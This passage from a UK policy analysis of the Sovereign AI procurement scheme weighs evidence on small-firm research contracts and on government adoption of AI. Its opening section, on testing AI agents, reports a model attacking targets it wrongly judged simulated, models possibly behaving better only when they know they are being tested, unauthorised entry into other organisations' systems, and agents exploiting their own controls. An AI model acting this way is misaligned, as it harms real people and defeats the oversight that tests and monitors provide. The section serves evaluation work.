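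In AISI's exercise, the five models that behaved well had only 44 runs between them. By the same arithmetic, even if all five had the same failure rate, 44 runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate as high as about 7%.

Testing typical letters is even less informative about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works once in 100 attempts, someone who sends 300 letters has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

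A harder problem is that models may recognise a test, or believe they are in one when they are not. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October report on the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results.

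A tester therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. They also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, because a supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning may find a plausible excuse there.

Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better in the follow-up work, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, an agent could pass a council's test and then behave worse with real letters. A firm could reduce this problem by making test letters indistinguishable from real ones and checking whether the agent's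 error rate changes after the trial.

Checking records afterwards helps only if the search is complete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and found three. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth case, from January 2026, was not found until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which an AI model then reviewed. This second search found no other case as serious. Most public bodies could not search on that scale, so they would do better to block dangerous actions in advance.

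### Could one contract keep pace with new models?

AISI found that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. At that rate, they would double four and a half times during an 18-month contract like Doubleword's. The risk would not necessarily grow as fast, but a test designed in the first month could easily miss what agents could do by the last month.

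Repeating the tests for each new model could also become expensive. Suppose 50 public-sector agents each change models six times a year, and each change requires a test of 30,000 letters. The annual cost would depend mostly on who marks the results:

| Method of marking | Cost per letter | Cost per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 10p | £3,000 | £900,000 |
| By staff | £1 | £30,000 | £9 million |

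A typical contract of £1 million to £3 million could pay for automated tests on this scale for a while, but not for staff to mark them all, which is a good reason to prefer automated marking. However, an AI model marking another model's work may overlook the same mistakes.

Evidence about controls, such as the council's block on changes to bank details, should last longer than evidence about a model's behaviour. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* gives some support for concentrating on design. It reports a trial of AI for finding security flaws in government code, in which many models performed about equally well with the right architecture and task design. But the trial measured how useful the models were, and equally useful models might still differ in how often they break rules.

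Even good controls need new tests as agents improve. The NCSC warned in its August advice that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls meant to contain them, and a more capable model would probably be better at this.

A contract of typical size could plausibly produce a tool that lists an agent's permissions, checks that its controls work and runs automated tests for a few common tasks, such as handling letters. A reliable risk score for any agent in any organisation is much less likely, because researchers still disagree about how to interpret the tests. The winner would also need to say when an assessment expires. At a minimum, a council should repeat it after changing the model, connecting the agent to another system or giving it a new permission.

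## Does buying research from small firms work?

Buying research from small firms can work, but the results depend heavily on how the buyer describes the problem and which firms win. The best evidence comes from two American studies of firms that narrowly won or missed an award. The UK has bought research from small firms in a similar way since 2001, but the evidence on how well this has worked is weaker.

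### The case for an early public customer

Companies tend to do less research than would be good for society, because others benefit from their discoveries without paying for them. Young companies also struggle to raise money for research, because investors cannot easily judge an unproven technology and a start-up has little to offer a lender as security. A public research contract is one way to pay for the work.

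David Connell, a Cambridge researcher who had also worked in venture capital, reviewed the UK's earlier programme for the government. In *Leveraging Public Procurement to Grow the Innovation Economy* (2017), he argued that a first customer keeps a firm's research focused on something a buyer needs and gives the firm credibility with other buyers. The contract can pay the full cost of the work without the founders having to give up shares, so they are under less pressure to sell the company early.

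One of Connell's examples is Photobit, which former NASA researchers and their associates founded in 1995 to sell an image sensor they had invented. The US Army paid it to develop a high-speed version for filming missile tests, and other defence agencies gave it contracts too. By 2000 Photobit had annual revenue of $20 million and could attract $26 million from investors including Intel. Its technology was later used in phone cameras.

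The UK government hopes its contracts will do the same for AI start-ups, according to an official notice quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. But Connell found his examples by tracing the histories of successful companies, which leaves out companies that won a contract but failed.

### The objections

The government may pay for work that firms would have done anyway. A firm with a promising product might have raised the money privately, in which case the contract mostly saves its investors money. Officials may also choose badly, since they usually know less about the technology than the firms do.

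Some firms may come to depend on public contracts. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* describes American companies, nicknamed "SBIR mills", that won repeated awards but rarely turned the research into something usable.

These objections are hard to test by comparing winners with losers, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with and might have grown faster even without the contract.

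### What happened to American energy start-ups

The US Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. Eleven federal agencies must spend 3.2% of their external research budgets on it. Firms first compete for a small Phase 1 award to test an idea, and the winners can apply for a larger Phase 2 award to develop it.

Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, got round the problem of comparing winners with losers by using confidential rankings of more than 4,500 firms that applied to two US Department of Energy offices between 1995 and 2013 (Howell, 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*). Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards the budget would cover.

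Suppose a competition had 11 applicants and money for two awards. The firms ranked second and third were probably about equally good, but only the second got one. If firms that narrowly won do better than firms that narrowly lost across hundreds of competitions, the award is the likely reason.

| Outcome | Effect of a Phase 1 award |
|---|---|
| Employees | +19% |
| Payroll | +29% |
| Revenue | +15% |
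| Average wages | +11% |
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | About +250% |

These are large effects for an award of at most $150,000. Howell found in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014) that winning also raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. This rise in private investment after public funding is strong evidence against the first objection. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found larger effects for firms that were short of money.

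The results also somewhat support the worry about firms that depend on awards. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect of the next one on its patents by 20%. Most firms applied only once, but seven each submitted more than 50 applications.

Phase 2 awards were much less effective than Phase 1 awards. An award of up to $1 million roughly doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents, a far smaller gain per dollar, and had no measurable effect on its staff, payroll, revenue or wages. Howell could not compare winners with near-misses as closely in Phase 2 because each competition had few applicants. But that weakness should have made the awards look better than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the lack of measurable growth.

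One possible reason is that the best firms did not apply for Phase 2. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied, and NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of Howell's research, reports signs that weaker firms were more likely to apply.

This raises doubts about Sovereign AI's contracts, which are typically worth £1 million to £3 million and so are closer in size to a Phase 2 award. But the comparison is imperfect because the Department of Energy was giving grants for technology it did not intend to buy. The study shows how early funding affects a firm, but provides little evidence about the effect of having the government as a customer.

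### Open and tightly specified competitions

The US military does buy some of what it funds, so its version of the programme is more like the UK scheme. Since 2018 the US Air Force has run two kinds of competition side by side. In conventional competitions, it asks for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, firms can propose any technology they think the Air Force might need.

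Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared firms on either side of the cut-off in both kinds of competition. They followed a main sample of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, until early 2023. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, so no single official could easily lift a favourite above the cut-off.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
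|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No effect |
| Further awards from the programme | No effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

About 11 of every 100 winners of open awards got a later defence contract that they would otherwise have missed. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 each compared with $150,000 for the others. The margins of error are wide, but the contrast held up in many checks. The study counted any later contract with the firm, even for a different technology, so it measures military use only roughly.

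Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Howell and colleagues looked separately at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, and winning an open award still helped them. They also found that the less specific conventional competitions led to more and better patents than the most specific ones.

The likely explanation is that firms knew of uses for their technology that the Air Force hadn't thought of. A winner could also tell investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023, though few winners will grow like that.

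The Small Business Technology Council objected that an early version of the study did not compare the open competitions with the traditional programme (*SBTC Comments on AFWERX Working Paper and AF Ventures Year in Review*, 2022). The later version makes that comparison directly. One of the study's authors worked for the Air Force, but the US government's independent auditor, the GAO, also looked at the new process and reported success in some areas (*Small Business Research Programs*, 2022).

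### Where the four UK competitions fall

The UK competitions fall between the two American extremes. The table runs from the most open to the most specific.

| Competition | What the buyer asks for |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, open | Any technology the Air Force might need |
| UK, NHS | AI that automates workflows, coordinates care or supports decisions |
| UK, computing | Hardware or software that makes public AI computing more efficient |
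| UK, AI agents | A way to assess agents, a way to reduce their risks, or both |
| UK, defence | Open, secure, modular AI that also works without a central network |
| US Air Force, conventional | A coating to replace silver paint on aircraft |

All four UK competitions describe a problem and let bidders decide what to build. Even the defence competition is far broader than a request for a particular coating. The four are most like the Department of Energy's competitions, which cover whole fields such as solar hardware and software. Small awards worked well in those competitions.

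The UK government's April proposal was closer to the Air Force's open model because it allowed projects that no department had asked for. Dropping that option made the government somewhat less likely to hear about uses it had not considered.

A better measure of openness would be how much the bids in each competition differ, which is the measure Howell and colleagues used. If every NHS bidder proposed AI note-taking, the competition would not be open in practice, even if its rules allowed other proposals.

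### Britain's own record

The UK copied the American programme in 2001 by setting up the Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), now called Contracts for Innovation. After a relaunch in 2008/09, it became the country's main programme for buying innovation, according to BEIS (2017), then the business department. Public bodies awarded £788 million through it between 2008 and 2020, according to *An Evaluation of the Small Business Research Initiative* (Steer Economic Development, 2022), a study for UKRI. That is more than four times the maximum budget of the new AI scheme.

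The Treasury set spending targets for the initiative of £100 million for 2014 and £200 million for 2015, but spending peaked at about £81 million in 2014/15 and fell by about a quarter the following year. Connell called the initiative an "orphan policy". Each department had to find the money in its own budget, and many did little.

Many projects also stopped after Phase 1. Between 2009/10 and 2015/16, departments awarded 2,076 Phase 1 contracts but only 454 Phase 2 contracts, or about 22% as many, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. Connell wanted 40% to 50% of projects to continue, as in the United States. At the Ministry of Defence, fewer than 14% did.

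Connell considered NHS England's programme the best. By February 2017, 67 of its projects had reached Phase 2, and over a quarter of those had led to sales to the NHS. Steer Economic Development later surveyed 237 winners across government, and 31% said that a public or private buyer had bought the product. A small minority earned most of the £139 million in extra sales that the winners reported.

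A product can succeed without helping the department that paid for it. Open Bionics developed an artificial arm for children through an NHS competition. The NHS did not buy it, but the company sold it privately in Britain and abroad, and grew from 10 employees to 35. The public sector benefited more from Transreport, which developed an app that lets disabled rail passengers book assistance. The company won a multi-million-pound contract from the rail industry and grew from four employees to 24.

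Steer Economic Development asked winners what they would have done without the money, and 60% said they would have dropped the project, though they have an obvious reason to say so. The results for unsuccessful applicants are more convincing. Of those surveyed, 59% had dropped their projects, 32% had continued in a reduced form, and 8% had carried on unchanged. Some of the rejected projects may have been weaker, but the figures suggest that most of the money paid for work that would not otherwise have happened.

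**Growth.** Winners' staff numbers grew 9.4% more between 2019 and 2020 than those of similar firms that had not applied. Steer Economic Development found no significant effect on turnover or productivity in its largest sample. In some of its comparisons for firms that won in 2011–15, productivity grew significantly more slowly at the winners, though one of these comparisons included only 70 winners. An earlier University of Manchester evaluation estimated a 12.7% gain in turnover, but it surveyed only 48 winners and left out defence.

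Steer Economic Development estimated that each £1 spent produced £1.53 to £4.07 in economic benefits. Both figures depend on generous assumptions.

The lower estimate includes sales that firms expected to make in future. Without those, the benefit falls to about 73p for each pound spent, so the programme had not yet paid for itself. The higher estimate rests on the assumptions that each winner employed 11 extra people for three years and that everything they produced was new to the economy, but many of those people could have done useful work elsewhere.

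But neither figure includes benefits to public services, because most departments had not measured them. Consultants for NHS England forecast that £73 million of contracts would bring the NHS benefits worth £1.2 billion to £1.9 billion by 2027. A tenth of that would cover the cost, but the forecast depended on hospitals adopting the products. Lichten, MacLure and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI) Healthcare programme* that the NHS programme was valuable for early-stage work and that wider adoption needed more attention.

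About half of SBRI applicants were in the South of England, and they won a similar share of the money, according to Castaneda-Navarrete and López-Gómez (2021). Economics Observatory's *Is public procurement the missing lever for UK industrial strategy* warns that public purchasing can reinforce such patterns. A national competition for AI firms could easily do the same, because many of the strongest bidders are in London.

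### Evidence from Europe

The European Union calls its version pre-commercial procurement. A public body pays several suppliers to develop rival solutions to the same problem, so it can compare them before deciding what to buy. This costs more at first than choosing one supplier, but it gives the buyer an alternative if a project fails.

European governments have used the method less than its supporters hoped. *Overcoming Legal Barriers for the Uptake of Innovation Procurement in the EU* (2025), by the EC Expert Group on innovation procurement, puts innovation at about 10% of public purchasing, compared with a goal of 20%, including 3% for research and development. Over 30 years the EU repeatedly added special procedures for buying innovation, but cautious officials chose not to use them.

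The UK scheme is also a special procedure. Its central budget should make it more attractive to departments, which do not have to pay for the whole trial themselves. But a few centrally funded trials will not change how the rest of government buys technology. The expert group wants public bodies to describe the problem instead of the solution in all their purchasing, as Sovereign AI has done in its four competitions.

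The evidence on what European grants do for firms is better. Santoleri et al. used the same kind of cut-off comparison as Howell to study an EU programme for small businesses. The grants improved firms' performance on a wide range of measures. Applicants who received an official mark of quality but no money did no better than before.

That result weakens the idea that government approval is valuable in itself. A contract gives a firm more than approval only if the trial produces evidence that convinces later customers.

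### Is the scheme the first of its kind?

Most of the competition's features are much older than the competition itself, although Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it a "first-of-its-kind scheme" at the launch, according to the health technology news site HTN.

| | US programme | SBRI | Sovereign AI's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1982 | 2001 | 2026 |
| Source of money | A share of agencies' research budgets, fixed by law | Mostly departments' own budgets | A central budget of up to £180 million |
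| Usual size of award | Up to $150,000, then up to $1 million (in 2013) | £50,000–£100,000, then £250,000–£1 million | £1 million–£3 million |
| Owner of the intellectual property | The firm | The firm | The firm |

SBRI already paid small firms the full cost of developing products for public bodies. The Cabinet Office ran its own version for digital technology, called GovTech Catalyst, and the Scottish Government ran one called CivTech. The UK's Defence and Security Accelerator has an open call like the Air Force's. A year before the launch, the Institute for Government (2025) urged departments to use contracts for innovation more.

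The scheme is unusual in having a central budget only for AI, run by a unit that can also invest in the winners and give them computing time. But Connell recommended a central fund in 2017, with phased payments that included some money upfront. He also suggested that the government might take options to buy shares in some firms, as In-Q-Tel, the CIA's technology fund, does. His fund would have grown to £200 million a year by 2023/24, more than the AI scheme can spend in total.

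The competition could fairly be called "the first central fund of its kind for AI in the UK". The broader claim could lead ministers to overlook the lessons of the earlier programmes.

### What may be different for AI firms in 2026

British AI firms raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund to scale homegrown tech champions* (2026). The scheme's maximum budget is 3% of the 2025 total.

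American awards helped most when firms were short of money, so a contract may change little for a company that investors already want to fund. AI start-ups took 27% of all UK venture capital in 2024, but ITPro reported that many were struggling to raise money. The government would probably get more for its money from the struggling firms, as long as their technology is good enough. A contract could still help a well-funded firm that needs a realistic place to test its product.

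AI products change much faster than energy hardware, and a firm may abandon its original design halfway through an 18-month contract. The Air Force's open awards lasted only three months and still had large effects. For the price of one £2 million contract, Sovereign AI could give 40 firms £50,000 each to test an idea, then offer larger contracts to the best. It would have to lower the scheme's £250,000 minimum, assess more bids and keep the application forms short. Howell reported that applying for an American award can take one or two employees two months.

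Open competitions seem to suit products that are easy to combine with others and have civilian buyers. Much AI software fits that description. Patents may be a poorer measure of success for AI companies than they were for energy firms, because an AI company can protect its work by keeping its code and data secret. Later sales would be a better measure.

A firm that won a US Air Force award could hope for later contracts worth hundreds of times as much. The US Department of Defense funds more research and development than any other organisation, and few British public bodies can offer contracts of comparable size. Investors will be less impressed by a UK trial if they doubt that a large purchase will follow.

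Sovereign AI could test how much of the American evidence applies by keeping every bidder's score and comparing how winners and bidders that narrowly lost fare over time. Steer Economic Development wanted to make that comparison for SBRI but did not have the data. Even with good records, the scheme may be too small for a clear answer. With 100 winners and 100 narrow losers, an effect on later contracts as large as the Air Force's would be statistically significant only about half the time.

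## Does a successful trial lead to wider public use?

A successful trial does not automatically lead to wider public use, because a contract under the scheme pays for development and testing, and departments remain free to ignore the result. Salvador pointed out on launch day that winning a contract would not guarantee later use across government. The UK government promised only "a credible route to wider adoption".

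A firm could meet the scheme's aims without selling anything more to the state. In its April request for information, republished by Stotles, the government said it wanted projects with a clear route to "public or private sector customers". A scheduling tool that sold well to private clinics would have met this aim even if it never spread through the NHS.

Sovereign AI comes closest to promising real use in the computing competition. It wants firms to work on "trialling and deploying" new hardware or software in the AI Research Resource, whereas it asks bidders in the other three competitions to build, develop or produce something. The Resource would be both the test site and the likely place of use, so a successful product would not have to be moved elsewhere.

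### The steps after a trial

If a scheduling tool has worked well in one hospital and the firm wants to sell it across England, the tool still has to get through five steps in each new organisation.

| Step | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the money | The budget holder | This year's budget has no room for it |
| Making a new purchase | The procurement team | A rival wins the competition |
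| Approving security and data use | Security and data protection staff | They do not accept another organisation's checks |
| Connecting old systems | IT staff and the systems' suppliers | Nobody has paid to update the old software |
| Training staff | Managers | Staff have no time to learn the tool |

Sovereign AI controls none of these steps. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, the tool would get through all five only about a third of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because a determined chief executive can push a project through several of them and an indifferent one can let it fail at the first.

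The scheme's central budget pays for the trial, but whoever uses the product afterwards has to pay for it. An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 ends in June 2028, two months into a financial year. If nobody has set money aside, the firm may have to wait until the next one starts in April 2029. At about £111,000 a month, the start-up in the earlier cash-flow example would spend £1.1 million in those ten months.

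The new purchase also needs its own legal basis. The research exemption, which probably covers the scheme's contracts, does not cover buying a finished service for general use. Sanchez-Graells noted that the separate rule on prototypes applies even if the benefits go beyond the public body that pays. One department could therefore skip a competition and fund a further prototype for others to use, but a national service is much more than a prototype.

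Defence and cyber security have a shorter route to a contract. Under the UK government's *PPN 025 Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement*, central government bodies may need to set aside some or all of the usual rules on competition and transparency to protect national security. The Ministry of Defence also opened a fast-track process in April 2026 that aims to buy software and AI in three months. CSIS compared this with a previous average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million, although many AI contracts would be smaller and should have taken less time anyway.

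A start-up cannot solve the problem of old computer systems alone. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, found that 21 of the 72 highest-risk old systems in a government improvement programme still had no money for repairs. A national rollout has to deal with old systems that a trial can avoid by taking place somewhere with better computers.

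Staff training depends on individual departments, which legally employ most civil servants. According to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog*, a report urged the civil service's operational delivery profession, the staff who run public services, to demand clear plans from its heads in each department. The plans would explain how staff get the time, skills and tools to improve services. Time is the hardest to provide, because offices must keep serving the public while staff learn a new system.

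### The government's record on AI pilots

The government has started many AI projects but has found it hard to expand them. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies about their use of AI. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. The office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reports that 70% were piloting or planning it.

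A year later, the Public Accounts Committee found little evidence of successful adoption at scale. DSIT, which was then in charge, had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from pilots, so departments risked paying for the same work twice. Skilled staff were also scarce. About half the posts in the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled.

The Government Digital Service's review, *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026), similarly reports that departments could run pilots well but that expanding them was slow and took a lot of resources. It covered the AI Exemplars, a group of projects that the Prime Minister had chosen to show what AI could do in public services. Teams struggled to show value early on, ran into procurement constraints and had data that was not ready. Several departments were also doing similar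 work in parallel.

The review did include some successes. AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community. This shows that the tools were used, but not how much time they saved. If each summary saved ten minutes, the total would be 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff for a year. The other main example was the NHS fund behind the chest-imaging programme, which ran well behind schedule.

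The Government Digital Service now wants fewer and larger projects, which it will run in close partnership with departments. It also wants to remove shared barriers centrally instead of leaving each project to deal with them. The procurement scheme, launched less than three months later, could fund dozens of separate contracts. The two approaches are compatible if the scheme finds products for the larger programmes to adopt. Otherwise, it could produce another set of promising pilots that don't lead to wider use.

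More recent figures show that AI use has spread, at least in a basic sense. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that 63% of departments have a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025. But a department could count as using AI if it had one chatbot for a few staff. The 2024 survey also covered a wider range of public bodies, so comparing its 37% with the newer figure of every department overstates the change.

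The expected savings are much larger than anything departments have promised so far. The government estimates that digital technology and AI could save £45 billion a year, or about 3.3% of public spending. According to Compare the Cloud, the Treasury's benchmark for itself is a net saving of about 1.5% by 2028–29. Dunton (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* that the National Audit Office called for better workforce planning to secure the £45 billion.

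Progress on the barriers has been slow. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Emran Mian, then DSIT's most senior official, postponed two pieces of work on old systems from January to autumn 2026: measuring what they cost and tracking the money for replacing them. A plan to improve how government buys AI slipped from January to September. Mian said most of the delays came from the time needed to find staff and coordinate with other parts of government.

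DSIT still intended to deliver everything it had promised, but it was broken up two months after the letter, and responsibility for public-sector AI moved to the Cabinet Office. The officials who must now remove the barriers are therefore in a different department from the one that made the promises.

### How much business reaches smaller firms

A start-up may struggle to win the larger contract even if a department wants to buy its tested product. Technology suppliers, charities and academics told the Public Accounts Committee that a few large companies dominate the AI market. They also complained that government buying methods suit a slower-moving industry and can tie a department to one supplier.

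Start-ups also complain about paperwork, and Sovereign AI concedes that long forms, complex requirements and tight deadlines often shut them out. Procurement was still widely criticised as complex after the Procurement Act 2023 took effect, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *The use of AI in public procurement* (2025).

The government replies that smaller firms already have ways to sell to public bodies. Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that the government's main purchasing list for AI gives public bodies access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of which are small or medium-sized. G-Cloud, whose latest version is G-Cloud 15, is a similar route for cloud services. Officials are also testing how to use the more flexible parts of the Procurement Act through a Commercial Innovation Hub.

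The 85% is a share of suppliers, not of spending. About 508 smaller firms are on the list, but they could still receive very little if the other 90 won most of the contracts. Being listed makes it easier for a department to buy from a firm, but doesn't give the department a reason to do so.

CSIS found that ten suppliers receive 39% of the Ministry of Defence's procurement budget. The other 61% goes to many other large companies as well as small firms, and some of the 39% reaches small firms through subcontracts. A start-up working as a subcontractor earns revenue, but the large company keeps the relationship with the customer and can replace the start-up.

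The ministry has given small firms more opportunities in AI than in ships or aircraft. It has a £900 million framework for software that supports military decisions, and half of the 26 suppliers on it are smaller UK firms. Arondite already sells to the armed forces, so it is well placed to use such frameworks. The Cabinet Office expects Arondite's project to help move AI "rapidly from development into frontline use". A winner in the NHS competition would have to persuade many more separate customers.

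A week after the scheme's launch, the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, published *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026). It argues that public bodies have significant scope to use procurement more strategically to shape markets. For AI start-ups, the size of the orders that follow a trial will probably matter more than the trial itself.

### Is this "hyperactive incrementalism"?

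Some researchers think the obstacles come from the way the UK makes AI policy. In *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, Critch and Luke (2025) describe nearly a decade of "hyperactive incrementalism", in which governments keep launching ambitious plans that are short-term, fragmented and poorly evaluated, and so leave the underlying problems in place. *The Political Quarterly* published the paper on 31 October 2025, ten months before the first competitions opened, so it criticises UK policy in general and not the scheme.

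The paper names five constraints on the government's plans. The scheme deals with them very unevenly.

| Constraint | What the scheme does about it |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Pays firms to get more output from public computers |
| Energy infrastructure | May reduce the power needed for each task, but adds no grid connections |
| Data quality | Can pay to connect a product to one department's data, but not to repair records across government |
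| Diffusion (the spread of AI through the economy) | Pays for trials, but not for wider use |
| Skills shortages | Can help winners recruit from abroad, but does not train the officials who would use the products |

The scheme is strongest on computing, but the shortage of computing capacity is far larger than it can fix. *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, Critch and Luke's summary of their paper, puts the UK's share of the world's computing capacity at only 3%. Much of that is not well suited to AI, and electricity costs more in the UK than in the United States, East Asia or the rest of Europe. Doubleword's threefold gain helps the government use the chips it has, but does not lower the price of electricity.

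The results on wider use are more mixed. Critch and Luke point out that AI adoption is highest in sectors that are already productive, such as finance and law, and low in health, hospitality and retail. By choosing the NHS, the government has at least aimed one competition at a lagging sector. But Critch and Luke also warn that the gains may go mainly to London and the South-East.

The scheme's history fits the description of hyperactivity quite well. Its planned budget more than doubled in eight months, and the department that launched Sovereign AI in April no longer existed by the end of July. Mian, too, cited considerable change in the government's plans and structures when explaining the late deadlines to the Public Accounts Committee.

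The criticism of incrementalism is less convincing, because starting with four competitions and adding more once the method has worked is a sensible way to spend money on uncertain technology. Small steps do harm mainly when nobody evaluates them or when the next minister replaces them with something else. Critch and Luke identify a pattern in past policies, but do not measure how much faster AI would have spread under steadier ones.

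The National Audit Office's *Cross-government* page lists a study of procurement innovation due in spring 2027. Doubleword will be only a few months into its project by then, so the study will come too early to judge what happens after the scheme's trials. In the meantime, public bodies can make their own checks using the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which is for organisations' audit and risk committees and covers expanding AI as well as planning it.

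### Ways to close the gap

The government could make wider use more likely by settling some of the five steps before a trial begins. It has three main ways to do this, each with a drawback.

A contract can give the department an option to buy the product on agreed terms if the trial meets its targets. Suppose several firms bid to test a tool that a department might later use in 50 offices. Because it faces competition, the winner agrees that if the trial succeeds, it will charge £40,000 a year per office, or £2 million a year in total. Without that agreement, it might ask for £60,000 per office after the trial, when it is the only firm with a proven product. If a rival is charging £30,000 by then, the department can let the option lapse.

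An option to buy after the trial needs clear targets, which are hard to set for immature technology. The firm may also charge more for the trial in return for fixing the later price in advance. And if the original contract is exempt from the Procurement Act, lawyers would have to check that the later purchase was lawful.

The government has gone further for AI hardware by promising to be a customer. In December 2026 it awarded £146.8 million to three firms, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, for systems that will go into the AI Research Resource, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). It used an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product if it meets a set standard. The average award is about £49 million, nearly five times the largest contract possible under the procurement scheme. Lumai also has a place to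 prove its product, because it is one of the companies whose technology the Scaling Inference Lab is testing.

A promise to buy a product if it meets a set standard works best when there is one buyer that knows what it needs. It would be much harder to write one for the NHS, where each trust has different systems and a tool that suits one may not suit another. Such a promise also exposes taxpayers to a larger loss if the product meets the standard but a better one appears.

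A second approach is to reserve money for adoption. According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence has set aside £1.6 billion until 2030 for its innovation unit and aims to spend 10% of its equipment budget on new technologies. If the procurement scheme reserved 20% of its £180 million, the resulting £36 million would pay for six products costing £2 million a year to run for three years, but would mean 18 fewer trials at £2 million each. This could be worthwhile, since a trial that isn't followed by adoption helps the public very little. However, officials might buy a mediocre product because they have to spend the money.

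The third approach is for organisations to share approvals. Suppose 100 hospital trusts each spend 20 working days checking the same tool, or 2,000 days in all. If one trust did the full assessment and all 100 spent five days on local checks, the total would fall to 520 days. The NHS's planned innovator passport follows this idea. Trusts would still need some local checks, because a tool that is safe in one hospital's systems can be risky in another's, and because an error in the shared assessment would affect every trust.

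Departments can also plan the trial and the working service together. The Department for Business and Trade's 2025 tender notice, *AI³ Delivery Partners Project*, covered both an "AI Lab" for quick experiments and an "AI Factory" for developing and running tools. This avoids a gap between the two stages, but the suppliers who run the experiments may then have an interest in finding them successful.

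Neither the UK government's launch announcement nor Sovereign AI's page about the scheme mentions an option to buy, a budget for adoption or shared approvals. The scheme supports wider use less directly, by having departments set the problems, funding the work of connecting products to existing systems and including a licence for public-sector use.

Sovereign AI could improve later competitions at almost no cost by asking each department, before it sets a problem, to name the official who would pay for a successful product and the budget they would use. If a department could not answer, its problem might still be worth researching, but bidders would know to look for customers elsewhere.

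## Will the scheme make Britain less dependent on foreign AI?

The scheme could make Britain slightly less dependent on foreign AI, mainly by giving public bodies an alternative if a supplier cuts them off. It is far too small to give the country its own leading AI models or supply of advanced chips.

### The layers of AI

A public service that uses AI relies on several layers of technology, and a country can control some but not others. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting listed the layers as data, computing power, infrastructure, models and applications. The table uses a similar list.

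| Layer | What it is | Competitions that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run models | Computing, if a firm proposes new hardware |
| Data centres | Buildings, servers and the software that manages them | Computing |
| Models | The trained systems that produce answers | Computing and defence, but only to run or swap models that others have made |
| Applications | The software that staff use | NHS, defence and AI agents |
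| Data | The records that applications draw on | NHS and defence, though neither is mainly about controlling data |

The largest gap is in frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The Secretary of State had told MPs that she wanted sovereign capability in these, as well as in chips and computing power, according to a speech in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. None of the four competitions asks firms to train a frontier model.

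A British application can also depend on a foreign model. A winner working for the NHS might write its own scheduling software but send every request to an American company's model. The published eligibility rules cover where a firm is registered and where it develops AI, but not whose model it uses. The competition on AI agents could increase the use of American models, because organisations with a good way to test agents would be more willing to adopt them, including those that run on American models.

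Definitions of technology sovereignty differ in how much control they require. The law firm Pinsent Masons defines it strictly, as infrastructure that is entirely operated, located and governed within one jurisdiction. In a March debate, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley suggested a simpler test, which is whether a foreign power could switch the technology off (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An American chip in Bristol would pass Wrigley's test if it kept working without its maker's permission.

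### How dependent is the government now?

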